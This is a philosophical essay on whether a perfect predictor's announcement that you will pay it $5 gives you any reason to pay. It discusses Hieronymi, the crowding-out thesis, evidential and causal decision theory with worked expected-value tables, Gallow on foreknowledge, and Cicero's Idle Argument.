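Hieronymi discusses several responses to unhappy cases, including finding a way to avoid the predicted decision and settling for the next-best outcome. Her examples include White's Pierre, who can't keep secrets, and Professor Procrastinate, who won't finish a review (both are covered in the section on paying now). Sometimes no strategy is available, as when an oracle tells Oedipus that he will kill his father. Hieronymi thinks his best option may be to keep resisting, even though he has strong reason to believe the prediction.

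She also describes a person who pretends that a prediction settles what he will do without any decision on his part, which Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith. The pretence has to fail, because anything he does intentionally still results from his decision. If he hands Omega $5 and explains that he was always going to do it, his explanation leaves out that he decided to pay.

If no good reason to pay has appeared when the moment comes and you pay anyway, Hieronymi thinks this is ordinary weakness of will, and no more puzzling because it was entirely predictable. You would still be wrong to pay, even though Omega correctly predicted that you would.

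### The case for keeping prediction out of decisions

Some philosophers would object to the consistency argument at line 3, because they think you can't treat your own payment as settled while you are deciding whether to make it. Hieronymi traces this idea to Kant, who tried to reconcile science with freedom by arguing that it cannot give us knowledge of the activity of the rational will. In the modern version, you can consider yourself from a theoretical standpoint, as someone whose behaviour you can predict, or from a practical standpoint, as someone with a choice to make, but you can't combine the two. In *Determining the Future*, Soteriou explores how this connects with our sense that the future is open.

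In *Decision and Prediction*, the handout for her paper, Hieronymi mainly argues against the claim that if you regard some part of the future as certain, it is impossible or unreasonable to decide about it from the same standpoint.

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler give a strong argument for treating your own acts differently from other events, one that does not rely on the metaphor of standpoints. Suppose you are thinking of running a marathon that allocates its places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place and, if you get one and nothing outside your control goes wrong, an 80% chance of actually running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but you have to treat the two figures differently. You can sensibly make your decision to run depend on whether you get a place, but not on whether you will run, because saying that you will run if you run is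 not a decision.

Marušić and Schwenkler argue that treating both figures as forecasts makes your view of the future incoherent. You conclude from your practical reasons that you will run, and from the evidence that there is a 20% chance that you won't. They compare this with forecasting whether Candidate X will enter an election, where you try to match your conclusion to a fact that doesn't depend on your reasoning. Your reasoning about whether you will run is supposed to settle the answer, so they think looking for the answer in the evidence is a mistake and a way of evading responsibility. They think you should use the evidence to judge how difficult the race will be, and respond by training harder or joining a running group.

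Hieronymi agrees that evidence of your weakness should affect your plans, but she thinks it can also support a prediction. She concedes that every decision involves alternatives, since you could answer yes or no to the question of whether to walk, but it doesn't follow that you have to regard both futures as real possibilities. When you settle whether two times two is four, you rule out the answer "no" without seriously imagining that it might be correct. The future has to be open only in the sense that it depends on your decision, and it can depend on your decision even when you are certain what you will decide.

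An opponent could say that you are certain about the job only because you have already made up your mind. Hieronymi therefore turns to cases where the certainty comes from someone else. Your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her, so you are confident too. But the decision is momentous, and you haven't made it yet because you don't yet see the reasons as she predicts you will. As you come to see them that way, you don't need to forget her prediction, and if anything, you will think that she knows you well.

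In a stranger example, you pay the neuroscientists to make sure that you decide to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning you decide to stay on the couch, but you remain confident that they will change your mind. At 7:30 you think "eh, fine" and go. Deciding to stay does not seem to require losing your confidence in them.

These examples seem to show that you can be certain you will do something and still decide to do it. They don't undermine Marušić and Schwenkler's point about responsibility, because a person can still use a forecast to evade it. But a perfect Omega is awkward for Marušić and Schwenkler's view. They hold that beliefs about your own future acts don't have to meet the usual standard of evidence when the acts are up to you. So if you decide to refuse, they would apparently let you believe that you will refuse, even though a being that is never wrong has just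 told you the opposite. They do allow that contrary evidence can stop such a belief from being knowledge, much as learning that you often make arithmetical mistakes can undermine your knowledge of a sum you have done correctly. Even so, Hieronymi's position fits Omega's case better, since it lets you accept lines 1 to 3 and reject line 4, though neither view gives you a reason to pay.

### Where the probability of paying goes

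Decision theory draws the same distinction in its formulas. If S stands for the possible states of the world, we can write EDT's value for an act A as:

V(A) = Σ<sub>S</sub> Pr(S | A) u(S, A)

To apply the formula, you suppose that you do A and work out how good things would then be. The formula includes the probability of each state given the act, but not the probability of the act itself. Suppose you are 90% sure that you will pay Omega, and you think there is a 50% chance of rain if you do. The probability that you pay and it rains is 0.45, and dividing by 0.9 gives a conditional probability of 0.5. If you were only 10% sure that you would pay, you would divide 0.05 by 0.1 and again get 0.5.

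For the bare announcement, we can treat dollars as utility and assume that nothing else is at stake. Paying is then worth −$5 and refusing is worth $0, however confident you are about which you will do:

| Your credence that you will pay | Value of paying | Value of refusing | What you should expect to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −$5 | $0 | $0.50 |
| 0.50 | −$5 | $0 | $2.50 |
| 0.99 | −$5 | $0 | $4.95 |

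The last column is $5 multiplied by your credence that you will pay. Omega's announcement can change this figure a lot, and knowing it would help you budget for the week. But it is a forecast of your losses, not an option you can choose. In every row, refusing is $5 better than paying.

Followers of CDT therefore refuse, and so do followers of EDT as long as they think they might refuse. The two theories agree here, unlike in Newcomb's problem, because you have already heard the announcement and refusing isn't evidence of any further gain or loss.

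In CDT, your credence about your own act can sometimes affect the calculation indirectly, through your credence about the state of the world. Suppose you face Newcomb's problem with the 99% accurate predictor and are 90% sure that you will take one box. Your credence that the opaque box is full should be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. Under CDT, the expected value is then $892,000 for taking the opaque box alone and $893,000 for taking both. Your confidence raises both values, but taking both boxes is still $1,000 better. The $5 case has no hidden box whose contents your confidence could be evidence about.

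### When refusing has probability zero

The table stops at 0.99 because EDT can't assign a value to refusing at 1. If you are certain that Omega is perfect, your credence that you will refuse is exactly 0, so finding the probability of a state given that you refuse would mean dividing 0 by 0. The value of refusing is therefore undefined rather than low, and EDT can't compare it with the value of paying, which is still −$5.

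A causal decision theorist can still ask what would happen if you refused. You would keep your $5, and Omega would have been wrong. To reason this way, she has to hold fixed that Omega spoke, but not that it spoke truly. She also can't use Isaacs and Levinstein's version of CDT unchanged, because it includes the probability of an act's effects conditional on the act, which is undefined here too. She can replace that with the probability that those effects would follow if you refused, which can be 1 even when you are certain that you won't refuse.

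A follower of EDT could leave any act that has probability 0 out of the options being compared. Paying would then be the best option because it would be the only one. This leads to the consistency argument's conclusion, but it would do so for any sum. If Omega announced that you would give it your house, giving away your house would also be the only option, and therefore the best.

Another repair is to keep your credence in every available act above 0. If you think there is one chance in a billion that you will refuse, the conditional probabilities are defined again, and refusing is worth $0, which is $5 better than paying. This holds however small the chance is, as long as it isn't 0. But you then no longer quite believe the story, which says that Omega is never wrong. Leong's warning about the driver in the desert applies here too, since what holds for a nearly perfect predictor may not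 hold for a perfect one.

You could also treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Karl Popper's axioms allow, instead of defining them by division. The probability that you keep your $5, given that you refuse, is then 1. Supposing that you refuse doesn't settle whether Omega made its first mistake, you misheard it, or the stranger was never Omega, but you keep the money in all of these cases. Refusing would be worse than paying only if it also brought some harm, and then the argument would rest on more than the announcement.

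Two other approaches avoid the division. You can evaluate a policy before Omega speaks, when refusing still has a positive probability, or you can deny that people have credences about their own choices while they deliberate. Later sections cover both approaches, including the betting arguments for the second.

### Does deciding to pay give you a reason?

So far, your certainty that you will pay has come from Omega. Perhaps it would give you more reason to pay if it came from having already decided to. Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether intending to do something gives you a reason to do it.

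Michael Bratman, whose 1987 book treats intentions as parts of plans, argued that an intention does not work by adding a reason to act. Suppose you have no reason to give Omega $5, and losing the money is a reason not to, but you foolishly decide to pay. If your decision created a reason to pay that outweighed the loss, you would be right to pay only because you had made a bad decision. Bratman called this bootstrapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists John Broome among the many philosophers who deny that intentions ever provide reasons.

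Intending an end still seems to require you to intend the means. If you intend to pay Omega in cash and believe that you have to visit a cash machine first, it seems irrational not to intend to go. Broome's solution, which Bratman later adopted, is that it is irrational to intend the end, believe that the means is necessary, and not intend the means, all at once. You can escape this combination by going to the cash machine, but also by giving up your plan to pay, which costs you nothing and saves you $5.

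Ruth Chang and Luca Ferrero, among others, have defended versions of the view that bootstrapping is less of a threat than it seems. Bratman's argument allows intentions to give reasons, as long as the acts they support would have been rational anyway. Suppose two equally good charities are collecting outside a shop and you have decided to give your $5 to one of them. Either gift would have been reasonable, so it is harmless to say that your decision gives you a reason to stick with the one you chose.

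Another of Bratman's objections also bears on this defence. If your intention to pay is just one more reason, you could weigh it against others and reasonably ignore it while still intending to pay. But someone who intends to pay and knows he has to go to the cash machine to do so, yet doesn't intend to go, is inconsistent however he weighs his reasons.

Even if the defence succeeds, it doesn't apply to giving the stranger $5, because that was not a reasonable option before you decided to do it. A bare announcement also gives you less reason to pay than a decision would, since the charity donor has chosen where her money goes, while you have only a stranger's word about where yours will go.

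## Deliberating about an act you are sure you will perform

If you believe Omega, your credence that you will pay should be at or near 1 while you are still deciding whether to pay. Hieronymi thinks you can be certain what you will decide and still have to decide it. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi disagree, arguing that you shouldn't have any credence about an act while you are choosing whether to do it. As Levi puts it, deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, you can't reach line 3 of the consistency argument, so it no longer matters what is wrong with line 4.

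Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this thesis and disputes Spohn's and Levi's arguments for the strong one. The weak thesis is that someone making a choice gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. If Omega is right 99% of the time about people like you, only the strong thesis rules out a credence of 0.99 that you will pay.

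In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) adjusts the weak thesis because a probability of 1 can fall short of absolute certainty. If you toss a fair coin forever, the share of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, but it is still possible that it won't. Levi therefore requires only that you regard each option as a serious possibility, even if its probability is 0. If you are absolutely certain that Omega is right, refusing is not a serious possibility for you, so on his view you aren't choosing between paying and refusing.

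### A bet you can make yourself win

In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's beliefs by the bets she would accept. If you would pay up to $7 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains tomorrow, your credence in rain is 0.7. This works because you can't affect whether it rains.

Now suppose you intend to refuse Omega, and someone offers you a ticket worth $10 if you hand over the $5. If you buy the ticket for $3 and then pay Omega, you have spent $8 and won $10, so you are $2 better off. The ticket is worth buying at any price below $5. A top price of $5 for a $10 ticket would normally show a credence of 0.5, but here it is simply the prize minus what you have to give Omega. If the prize changes, so does the credence you appear to have:

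| Prize if you pay Omega | Most you should offer for the ticket | Credence this would normally show |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $0 | 0 |
| $6 | $1 | 0.17 |
| $10 | $5 | 0.50 |
| $20 | $15 | 0.75 |
| $100 | $95 | 0.95 |

You learn nothing about Omega or yourself from one row to the next. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain the problem by listing every combination of act and bet. If you buy the $10 ticket for p dollars, you end up with 5 − p if you pay Omega and −p if you refuse. If you don't buy it, you end up with −5 if you pay and 0 if you refuse. You should choose the combination with the largest payoff, and none of the four payoffs depends on your credence that you will pay.

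Levi's own argument uses a bet on the option you prefer. Applied to Omega, it runs as follows:

1. You can pay or refuse, and you prefer to refuse.
2. Someone offers you a ticket worth $10 if you refuse. You can now combine either act with buying or not buying the ticket.
3. Buying the ticket and refusing is better than refusing without it at any price below $10.
4. So your fair price is $10, the full value of the prize. If fair prices measure credences, you are certain that you will refuse.
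5. If you are certain that you will refuse, paying is not a serious possibility, and by the weak thesis it is not one of your options.
6. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every choice, which would leave a theory of rational choice with nothing to rule out.

Levi argues that if you have credences about which option you will choose, and they set your betting prices, the principles of rational choice never rule out any option. He would rather give up the credences, though he doesn't claim that they are contradictory.

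Your top prices for the two tickets also conflict. The price for the ticket on refusing suggests a credence of 1, while the price for the $10 ticket on paying suggests 0.5. Those add up to 1.5, but the probabilities of two acts that exclude each other can't add up to more than 1.

Rabinowicz objects to step 4. If you pay $10 for the ticket on refusing, the best you can do is break even, so you should hesitate if you have any doubt that you will refuse. In Omega's case you have an obvious reason for doubt. Levi answers that buying the ticket and refusing is a single option under your control. If you aren't sure that you would carry it out, it isn't one of your options. Someone offered the bet on its own, with no control over the act, can have a credence about the act because she isn't deliberating about it.

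Rabinowicz also thinks Levi's reasoning would make you certain of choosing each of two equally good options. Levi replies that you would be certain only of choosing one or the other.

Even if the betting argument works, it may show only that bets are a bad way to measure these credences. Rabinowicz concludes that when offering a bet changes the probability of the event, betting prices no longer reveal that probability, though it may still exist. Similarly, a hot thermometer gives a false reading in a thimble of cold water, but the water had a temperature before you put the thermometer in. Levi acknowledges that his argument assumes credences match betting prices. Without that assumption, the case against these credences depends on whether they have any use.

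### What use are they?

Spohn argued that your credences about your own acts have no role in deciding what to do. Refusing Omega was $5 better than paying whether your credence that you would pay was 0.10 or 0.99. If a probability never helps you to evaluate an option, Spohn sees no reason to include it in a theory of choice. Levi agrees and calls such credences a "useless epiphenomenon".

Levi concludes from this that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem if you know only that 99% of the predictor's forecasts of each kind come true. To work out how likely a forecast is given your choice, you then need a probability for each forecast, and those probabilities commit you to a credence about what you will choose. If you think there is a 70% chance that the predictor forecast one box, for example, your credence that you will take one box must be 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about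 0.7. Levi's objection has less force against Neal's version, which gives separate accuracy figures for one-boxers and two-boxers. But it does affect the earlier calculation of Pr(A | O), which started with your credence that you would pay. By Levi's standards, you can't do that calculation about yourself while you are choosing, though you can do it about a stranger.

Some causal decision theorists have a use for these credences. In Death in Damascus, you have to go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose. As Gallow (2021) explains in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, if Death's predictions are perfect and you are 80% sure that you will go to Aleppo, you should be 80% sure that he is there, so CDT favours Damascus. If you then become confident that you will go to Damascus, CDT favours Aleppo. Gallow thinks CDT is right about which city would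 save you, but he considers it a fault that its advice depends on what you expect to do. Your credence about your own choice matters in this puzzle only as evidence of where Death is, and in the $5 case it isn't evidence of anything else that matters to you.

The philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, accepts that the probability of an act should play no part in deciding whether to do it. Liu and Price cite his view that it is always a mistake to conclude that you should do something because you are likely to do it, which directly contradicts line 4. But he thinks that we need credences about our own acts to explain what causes us to act.

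In Joyce's model, these credences change as you deliberate. You might start out thinking you are as likely to decide to pay as to decide to refuse. As you notice that paying gets you nothing, you become more confident that you will decide to refuse, and when you are certain of it, you have decided. Joyce denies that this is wishful thinking, because the belief makes itself true. He infers that you may ignore any evidence about how likely you are to perform an act, provided that you are deliberating about it now and think it depends only on your decision.

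Liu and Price doubt that you are justified in ignoring the evidence just because your belief will make itself true. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever side lands face up will be correct, but you could still have good evidence beforehand about how the coin will land. Omega's announcement is evidence of this kind. If you become certain that you will refuse, your belief can be true only if the announcement is misleading.

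### Hájek's objections and the replies

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the crowding-out thesis outright. He answers arguments for it based on agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory, and suggests many theoretical roles for credences about one's own options. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote several of his objections.

One problem with the thesis is that it makes credences appear and vanish without new evidence. In the afternoon you think there is a 50% chance that you will order red wine with dinner. At seven o'clock you start to think about which wine to have, and your credence disappears until you have chosen. Bayesians normally expect credences to change only in response to evidence.

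The gap also spreads to other beliefs. In an example of Hájek's, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about going to Iraq, he can't have one about whether she will worry. Similarly, if the $5 is your bus fare and you can't have a credence about paying, you can't say how likely you are to walk home. Your credence about paying therefore has a practical role, since you use it to judge how likely the consequences are.

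Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers can have a credence about your choice when you cannot, even though you know more about your own wishes. Suppose Omega tells a crowd that whoever has cloakroom ticket 12 will pay, and you are confident that this person will. Then you find ticket 12 in your pocket. On the crowding-out thesis, you have to give up your credence as soon as you start deciding whether to pay, although Omega's forecast hasn't changed.

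Liu and Price reply that gaps like these are ordinary. Their detective, Marple, was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she discovered new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. Reporting that she is 75% confident would now be misleading, but nobody can yet say what figure should replace it. Liu and Price treat deliberation as the same general kind of updating and think it leaves a similar gap.

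You could say instead that Marple still has a credence of 0.75 and is about to revise it. Liu and Price don't object to this, which is why they think much of the dispute is about what "credence" means. If a credence has to show up in your bets, as it does for Ramsey, you have none about the choice you are making, though you may well have one if the word also covers a stored record of what you used to expect. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as partly a belief, while Levi reserves "prediction" for something based on independent evidence. On Liu and Price's reading, Joyce and Levi agree about almost everything else.

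Liu and Price do think one part of the thesis survives, and they explain it with philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not your state of mind. In their example, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks whether you will have toast, and then whether you expect to order toast today. While you are still deciding, her second question only repeats the first. Your phone might forecast your breakfast order well, but Liu and Price would not count its forecast as your own view, since the phone doesn't share responsibility for your decision. On this account, Omega's announcement is like the phone's forecast. You can know what Omega predicted, but you still have to decide whether to pay.

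In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova accepts many of Hájek's objections but argues that he attacks the wrong version of the thesis. She thinks the real puzzle is about things that are hard to do, such as quitting smoking or training for a marathon, rather than easy things like choosing a wine. People resolve to do hard things all the time, but if your record suggests that you will probably give up, it seems irrational to believe that you will succeed and insincere to resolve to try.

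Vavova proposes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. Like Marušić and Schwenkler, she thinks you should use the odds to plan for difficulty rather than treat giving up as if it were losing a lottery, an attitude that may cause you to fail. A smoker who knows that most attempts fail can arrange support and avoid quitting at a stressful time. Vavova suggests that your credence in failure might be lower than the known chance of it, or that the evidence might count for less when the act is up to you, but she leaves the details open.

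Refusing Omega looks as easy as choosing a wine. On Vavova's account, you could take the announcement as a warning that refusing will be harder than it looks, and you might ask a friend to hold your wallet. Used this way, the prediction would help you refuse.

### Forecasts and crystal balls

Omega might have made its forecast by studying your character, or it might have seen you pay in a crystal ball. Gallow defines foreknowledge as information at least partly about the future and caused by the future events it is about. He calls any source of foreknowledge an oracle, such as a time traveller or a prophetic dream, and assumes that oracles are generally accurate. An oracle's report that you will pay is caused by your paying, whereas an ordinary forecast has past causes, some of which may also influence your choice.

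The difference affects what you can hold fixed when you ask what would happen if you chose differently. Gallow's rule is to hold fixed whatever your choice doesn't affect. If Omega based its prediction on your past, you can hold fixed that it said "you will pay", and your refusal would make the statement false. If it saw your choice in a crystal ball, you can't hold the statement fixed, because Omega might have said something else, or nothing, if you were going to refuse.

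Gallow illustrates this with two Christmas presents, one for you and one for your sister, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. An oracle tells you that the toy is in the present you will put a reindeer sticker on. Santa has already packed both presents, so the sticker can't change what you get, even if the oracle's statement makes it tempting to put it on your own. Suppose yours contains the toy and you put the sticker on it. If you had put it on your sister's instead, she would still have got the coal, and the oracle would very likely have told you that the present with the sticker contained coal. So you should hold fixed what is in the presents, not what the oracle said.

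You can rely on an oracle's report if it concerns something your choice doesn't affect. Suppose a $50 ticket pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle says it will land tails. Buying the ticket won't change how the coin lands, so you should keep your $50.

In Gallow's closest case to the bare announcement, you choose between $1 and $100 after an oracle tells you that you will take the $1. He thinks you should take the $100. Starting to lean towards it is evidence that the oracle was wrong or that you have misremembered what it said, so you should become less confident in the prediction. If you take the $1, the oracle was right and you chose badly. Gallow's advice is the same whether or not you will follow it.

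Reuben Stern suggests holding the foreknowledge fixed while you compare your options. Gallow objects that, to evaluate the option the oracle has said you won't take, you would have to imagine taking only the $1 and also only the $100. If the oracle says only that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes, you can hold that fixed, but then taking the $1 looks just as good as taking the $100.

The same thing would happen if Omega told you only that you will be $5 poorer in a minute. If you held that fixed, you would lose $5 whether you paid or refused. Of all the views, this one comes closest to the forum participant's remark that you may as well hand over the money straight away. But it would make paying only as good as refusing, and even that depends on assuming your decision can't affect the loss, when you could prevent it by keeping the $5.

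### Can the consistency argument start?

These views disagree about whether you can reach line 3 while you are still deciding:

| View | Can you expect to pay while deciding? | What your expectation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Spohn and Levi | No, though an onlooker can | Nothing while you are choosing |
| Rabinowicz | Yes, even if bets can't measure how strongly | Stand as a forecast of your act |
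| Joyce | Yes, but you may ignore Omega's evidence | Help to explain what causes your act |
| Hájek | Yes | Tell you how likely you are to need another way home |
| Vavova | Yes | Warn you that refusing may be hard |
| Liu and Price | Not in Ramsey's sense, but you can know Omega's forecast | Remain available as a record |
| Gallow | Yes, though deliberating may make you less sure | Give way if you lean towards refusing |

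The views in the table that let you expect to pay allow the consistency argument to start, but none of them supports line 4. Joyce explicitly rejects it, and Gallow's advice about the $1 contradicts it. Rabinowicz and Hájek defend your right to have the credence, but that doesn't make the credence a reason to pay.

A prediction can give you a reason to do what was predicted if you care whether it comes true. Liu and Price mention someone who does what she predicted she would do to prove herself right. Likewise, you might pay because you would enjoy helping Omega keep its perfect record. But then your reason would be that you want Omega to be right, and if that is worth less than $5 to you, you should still refuse, however sure you are that you will pay.

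## The argument for paying now because you will pay later

The argument for paying now is that if you are going to pay in the end, and paying now would spare you a seizure or a lightning strike, then $5 is a small amount to pay to avoid it. Wanting to avoid a seizure is a much better reason to pay than wanting Omega to be right, which is an odd reason to give up $5.

This argument compares the cost of paying now with the cost of paying later. It doesn't need to infer "you should do it" from "you are certain to do it", so the objections to the consistency argument don't refute it. Whether it succeeds depends on how likely the later payment is, how much it would hurt, and whether paying now would prevent it.

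### One minute to pay

The forum participant who proposed the argument described his one-minute deadline to another participant and asked what their plan would be for that minute. He did not accept that a person with the right decision theory would never be in this position, because nobody can rule out a brain haemorrhage halfway through the conversation.

The other man said he would ask Omega to teach him psychology, and would give it nothing if it didn't answer. When asked whether he would at least be frightened in the last five seconds, he said he could think about Omega only in the abstract, so he couldn't predict his reaction accurately, but he expected to be more curious than anything else.

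Someone else found the thought terrifying, perhaps enough to make him pay at once. He also considered putting the cash in one of twenty black boxes and giving Omega a box at random. He didn't explain this plan, but it would let the prediction come true harmlessly, because he happened to pick the box with the cash rather than because he had a stroke.

Whether you should grow more frightened as the minute passes depends on Omega's accuracy. Suppose Omega makes the one-minute forecast to 100 people who are determined to refuse, and only 10 of them pay. Eight change their minds and pay in the first 50 seconds, and two have accidents in the last 10. At the start, each person has a 10% chance of paying and a 2% chance of an accident. After 50 seconds, 92 people still have their money and two of them are about to have accidents, so the risk of an accident is 2.2%, only slightly higher than at the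 start. The chance of paying at all has fallen from 10% to 2.2%.

A perfect Omega would have spoken only to the 10 who pay. They start with a 20% chance of an accident, and anyone who still has his money after 50 seconds is about to have an accident, unless paying then can prevent it. Even so, he had no reason to pay in the first second. If he knew that accidents happen only in the last 10 seconds, he could wait until just before then in case somebody gave him a good reason to pay, and pay the same $5 if nobody did.

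### How likely must a later payment be?

Let c be the cost of paying now, d the extra harm you suffer if you pay later, and q the probability that you will pay later if you refuse now. Refusing gives you a probability q of losing c + d, and otherwise costs you nothing. Its expected cost is therefore q(c + d), and paying now is better when:

q(c + d) > c, or equivalently q > c / (c + d)

If you would pay $5 now and the extra harm is worth $20, the threshold is 5/25, or 0.2. Greater harm lowers it:

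| Extra harm if you pay later | Paying $5 now is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| $0 | No value of q is high enough |
| $5 | 0.5 |
| $20 | 0.2 |
| $95 | 0.05 |
| $4,995 | 0.001 |

If paying later does you no extra harm, you gain nothing by paying now, even if you are certain to pay eventually. The participant who said you may as well hand the money to a perfect Omega right away added that, with an imperfect one, you might as well wait to see why you end up paying. (At the bottom of the table, a great enough harm makes even a tiny q sufficient, which is the source of the trouble in Pascal's mugging.)

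d has to be an average over all the ways you might come to pay, including pleasant ones. Suppose you are certain to pay $5 later if you refuse now. There is a 90% chance that you will pay because a passer-by gives you $10 to do it, which leaves you $5 better off, and a 10% chance that you will pay because of an accident that costs you another $50. Refusing now is then worth 0.9 × $5 − 0.1 × $55 = −$1, which is better than losing $5 straight away, even though you are certain to pay either way.

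Paying now also has to prevent the later payment. If Omega foresaw you handing over $5 at noon during a seizure, giving it $5 at eleven does not make that forecast true, and an infallible Omega will still get its money at noon. Let e be the probability that you will make the harmful later payment even after paying now. Paying now then costs c + e(c + d) on average, so it is better when:

q − e > c / (c + d)

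In the $5 and $20 case, paying now is worth it only if it lowers the chance of the harmful payment by more than 20 percentage points. If it only lowers the chance from 100% to 90%, you should refuse.

### A debt with a late fee

Suppose you owe a parking company $5. If you don't pay by Friday, it will try to take the $5 plus a $20 late fee from your wages, and it succeeds with 95% of the people who miss the deadline. Your q is 0.95, so refusing costs you 0.95 × $25, or $23.75, on average. If you pay, you get a receipt, so e is close to 0. You should obviously pay now.

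The company will pursue you however firmly you resolve to refuse, so the later payment is likely and your decision barely affects it. Omega doesn't pursue people who refuse, so its announcement can make you very confident that you will pay without making it at all likely that you will pay after refusing.

Suppose 1,000 people hear the announcement and 990 of them pay. Of these, 989 pay immediately, some because they are generous and some because they are afraid of what will happen if they don't. The other 11 people refuse at first, and only one of them pays later, after an accident. If you know nothing that sets you apart from the rest, your credence that you will pay should be 99%. But q is the proportion of those who refused at first and later paid, which is 1 in 11, or about 0.09. Refusing costs 1/11 × $25, or about $2.27, on average, so it is better than paying $5. The two probabilities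 are related as follows:

Pr(you pay) = Pr(you pay now) + Pr(you refuse now) × q

Here, that is 0.989 + 0.011 × 1/11 = 0.99. Nearly all the payments come from people who never tried refusing. If more people accepted the pay-now argument, Omega's announcement would come true even more often, but refusing would be no more dangerous.

### When Omega cannot be wrong

If Omega is infallible, Pr(you pay) is 1, so by the equation either you are certain to pay now or q is 1. Omega has said that you will pay but not when, so you can refuse for the moment without proving it wrong. EDT can't assign a value to refusing for good, because that has probability 0. But as long as a follower of EDT thinks she might refuse now, she can compare losing $5 now with losing $25 later, and so she pays now.

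Whether a follower of CDT should pay now depends on what would cause the later payment. The following case and its numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Omega makes its announcement to two groups of people. The first group will pay freely, and they are healthy. Everyone in the second group will refuse, but they have a medical condition, and the strain of refusing will bring on a seizure during which they hand over $5 and suffer $20 worth of harm. Paying freely would prevent the seizure. You don't know whether you have the condition, and your losses are:

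| | You are healthy | You have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| You pay freely | $5 | $5 |
| You refuse | $0 | $25 |

Nobody ends up with the $0, because a healthy person who refused would prove Omega wrong, but a follower of CDT still takes that outcome into account.

Her health is already settled, so she uses her present credence about it. Let p be her credence that she will pay freely. Since only healthy people do that, p is also her credence that she is healthy. (She can't make this calculation if Spohn and Levi are right that she has no credence about a choice she is still making, but Hájek thinks she can have one.) The expected cost of refusing is (1 − p)(c + d), which is less than c when:

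p > d / (c + d)

With a payment of $5 and harm worth $20, the threshold is 0.8:

| Credence that you will pay freely | Expected cost of paying | Expected cost of refusing | CDT favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $5 | $1.25 | Refusing |
| 0.80 | $5 | $5.00 | Neither |
| 0.50 | $5 | $12.50 | Paying |
| 0.05 | $5 | $23.75 | Paying |

If she expects to pay, she is probably healthy and has little to fear from refusing, so CDT favours refusing. If she then becomes confident that she will refuse, she probably has the condition, so CDT favours paying, and she has a reason to change her mind again.

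Death in Damascus has the same structure. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced it to decision theory in 1978, using an old story about a man who flees to another city to escape Death and finds Death waiting there. CDT recommends the city he expects not to choose, so its recommendation changes when his credence that he will choose a given city passes 0.5. In the $5 case, the change comes at 0.8 because refusing can cost you much more than paying.

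EDT gives different answers in the two puzzles. The man dies whichever city he goes to, so EDT gives him no reason to prefer either. In the $5 case, everyone who pays freely loses $5 and everyone who refuses loses $25, so EDT favours paying.

James Joyce and some other causal decision theorists propose that you keep revising your credence until neither option looks better. Here you would stop at 0.8, where both options have an expected cost of $5. But suppose 100 people do this, and 80 pay while 20 refuse. Together they lose 80 × $5 + 20 × $25 = $900, or $9 each on average, although each expected to lose only $5 either way.

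On one view, the mistake is to let an expectation about your own choice affect it at all. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, White considers someone who takes the fact that he will probably stay in bed as a reason to get up. If he decides to get up, he is no longer likely to stay in bed, so he has lost his reason for getting up. White concludes that the likelihood of making a choice can't count for or against it. But in the $5 case the likelihood is evidence about your health, while in White's example it isn't evidence of anything else. Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, doesn't think it is fallacious to take your prior beliefs about what you will do into account when deciding, even if you end up mispredicting yourself or acting against your own preferences.

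CDT's advice is stable if paying can't prevent the seizure, a possibility that the pay-now argument's own author raised. In that case, paying only loses you $5, so a follower of CDT refuses whatever her credence is. A follower of EDT still pays, because paying freely would be good news about her health. This is the smoking lesion problem again, with $5 as the price of what Lewis called managing the news.

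### The Idle Argument

The pay-now argument assumes that you will pay whether or not you do so willingly now. Ancient philosophers discussed a similar assumption in what they called the Idle Argument, or lazy argument. Cicero gives it in *On Fate*, which Logic Museum prints in Latin and English. It is about someone who is ill:

1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
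2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero says that this reasoning would put an end to all action. He also shows that the argument can be made without fate, by saying instead that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity. This version is closer to Omega's case, where all you have is a true statement about your future.

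Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He distinguished simple events from events that are fated together with others. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. But Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, your recovery and your calling a doctor may be fated together.

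The same distinction applies to paying Omega. A debt that the company will take from your wages is close to a simple event, but for most of the 990 payers in the earlier example, the payment was fated together with their willingness to pay. Saying that they would have paid even if they had been unwilling is like saying that Milo would have wrestled without an opponent. Chrysippus's distinction therefore undermines the second line of the pay-now argument, that something else will make you pay if you don't pay willingly now.

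You can't tell from his reply which kind of event your own payment is. To find out, you need to know what would happen if you refused, which is what q measures.

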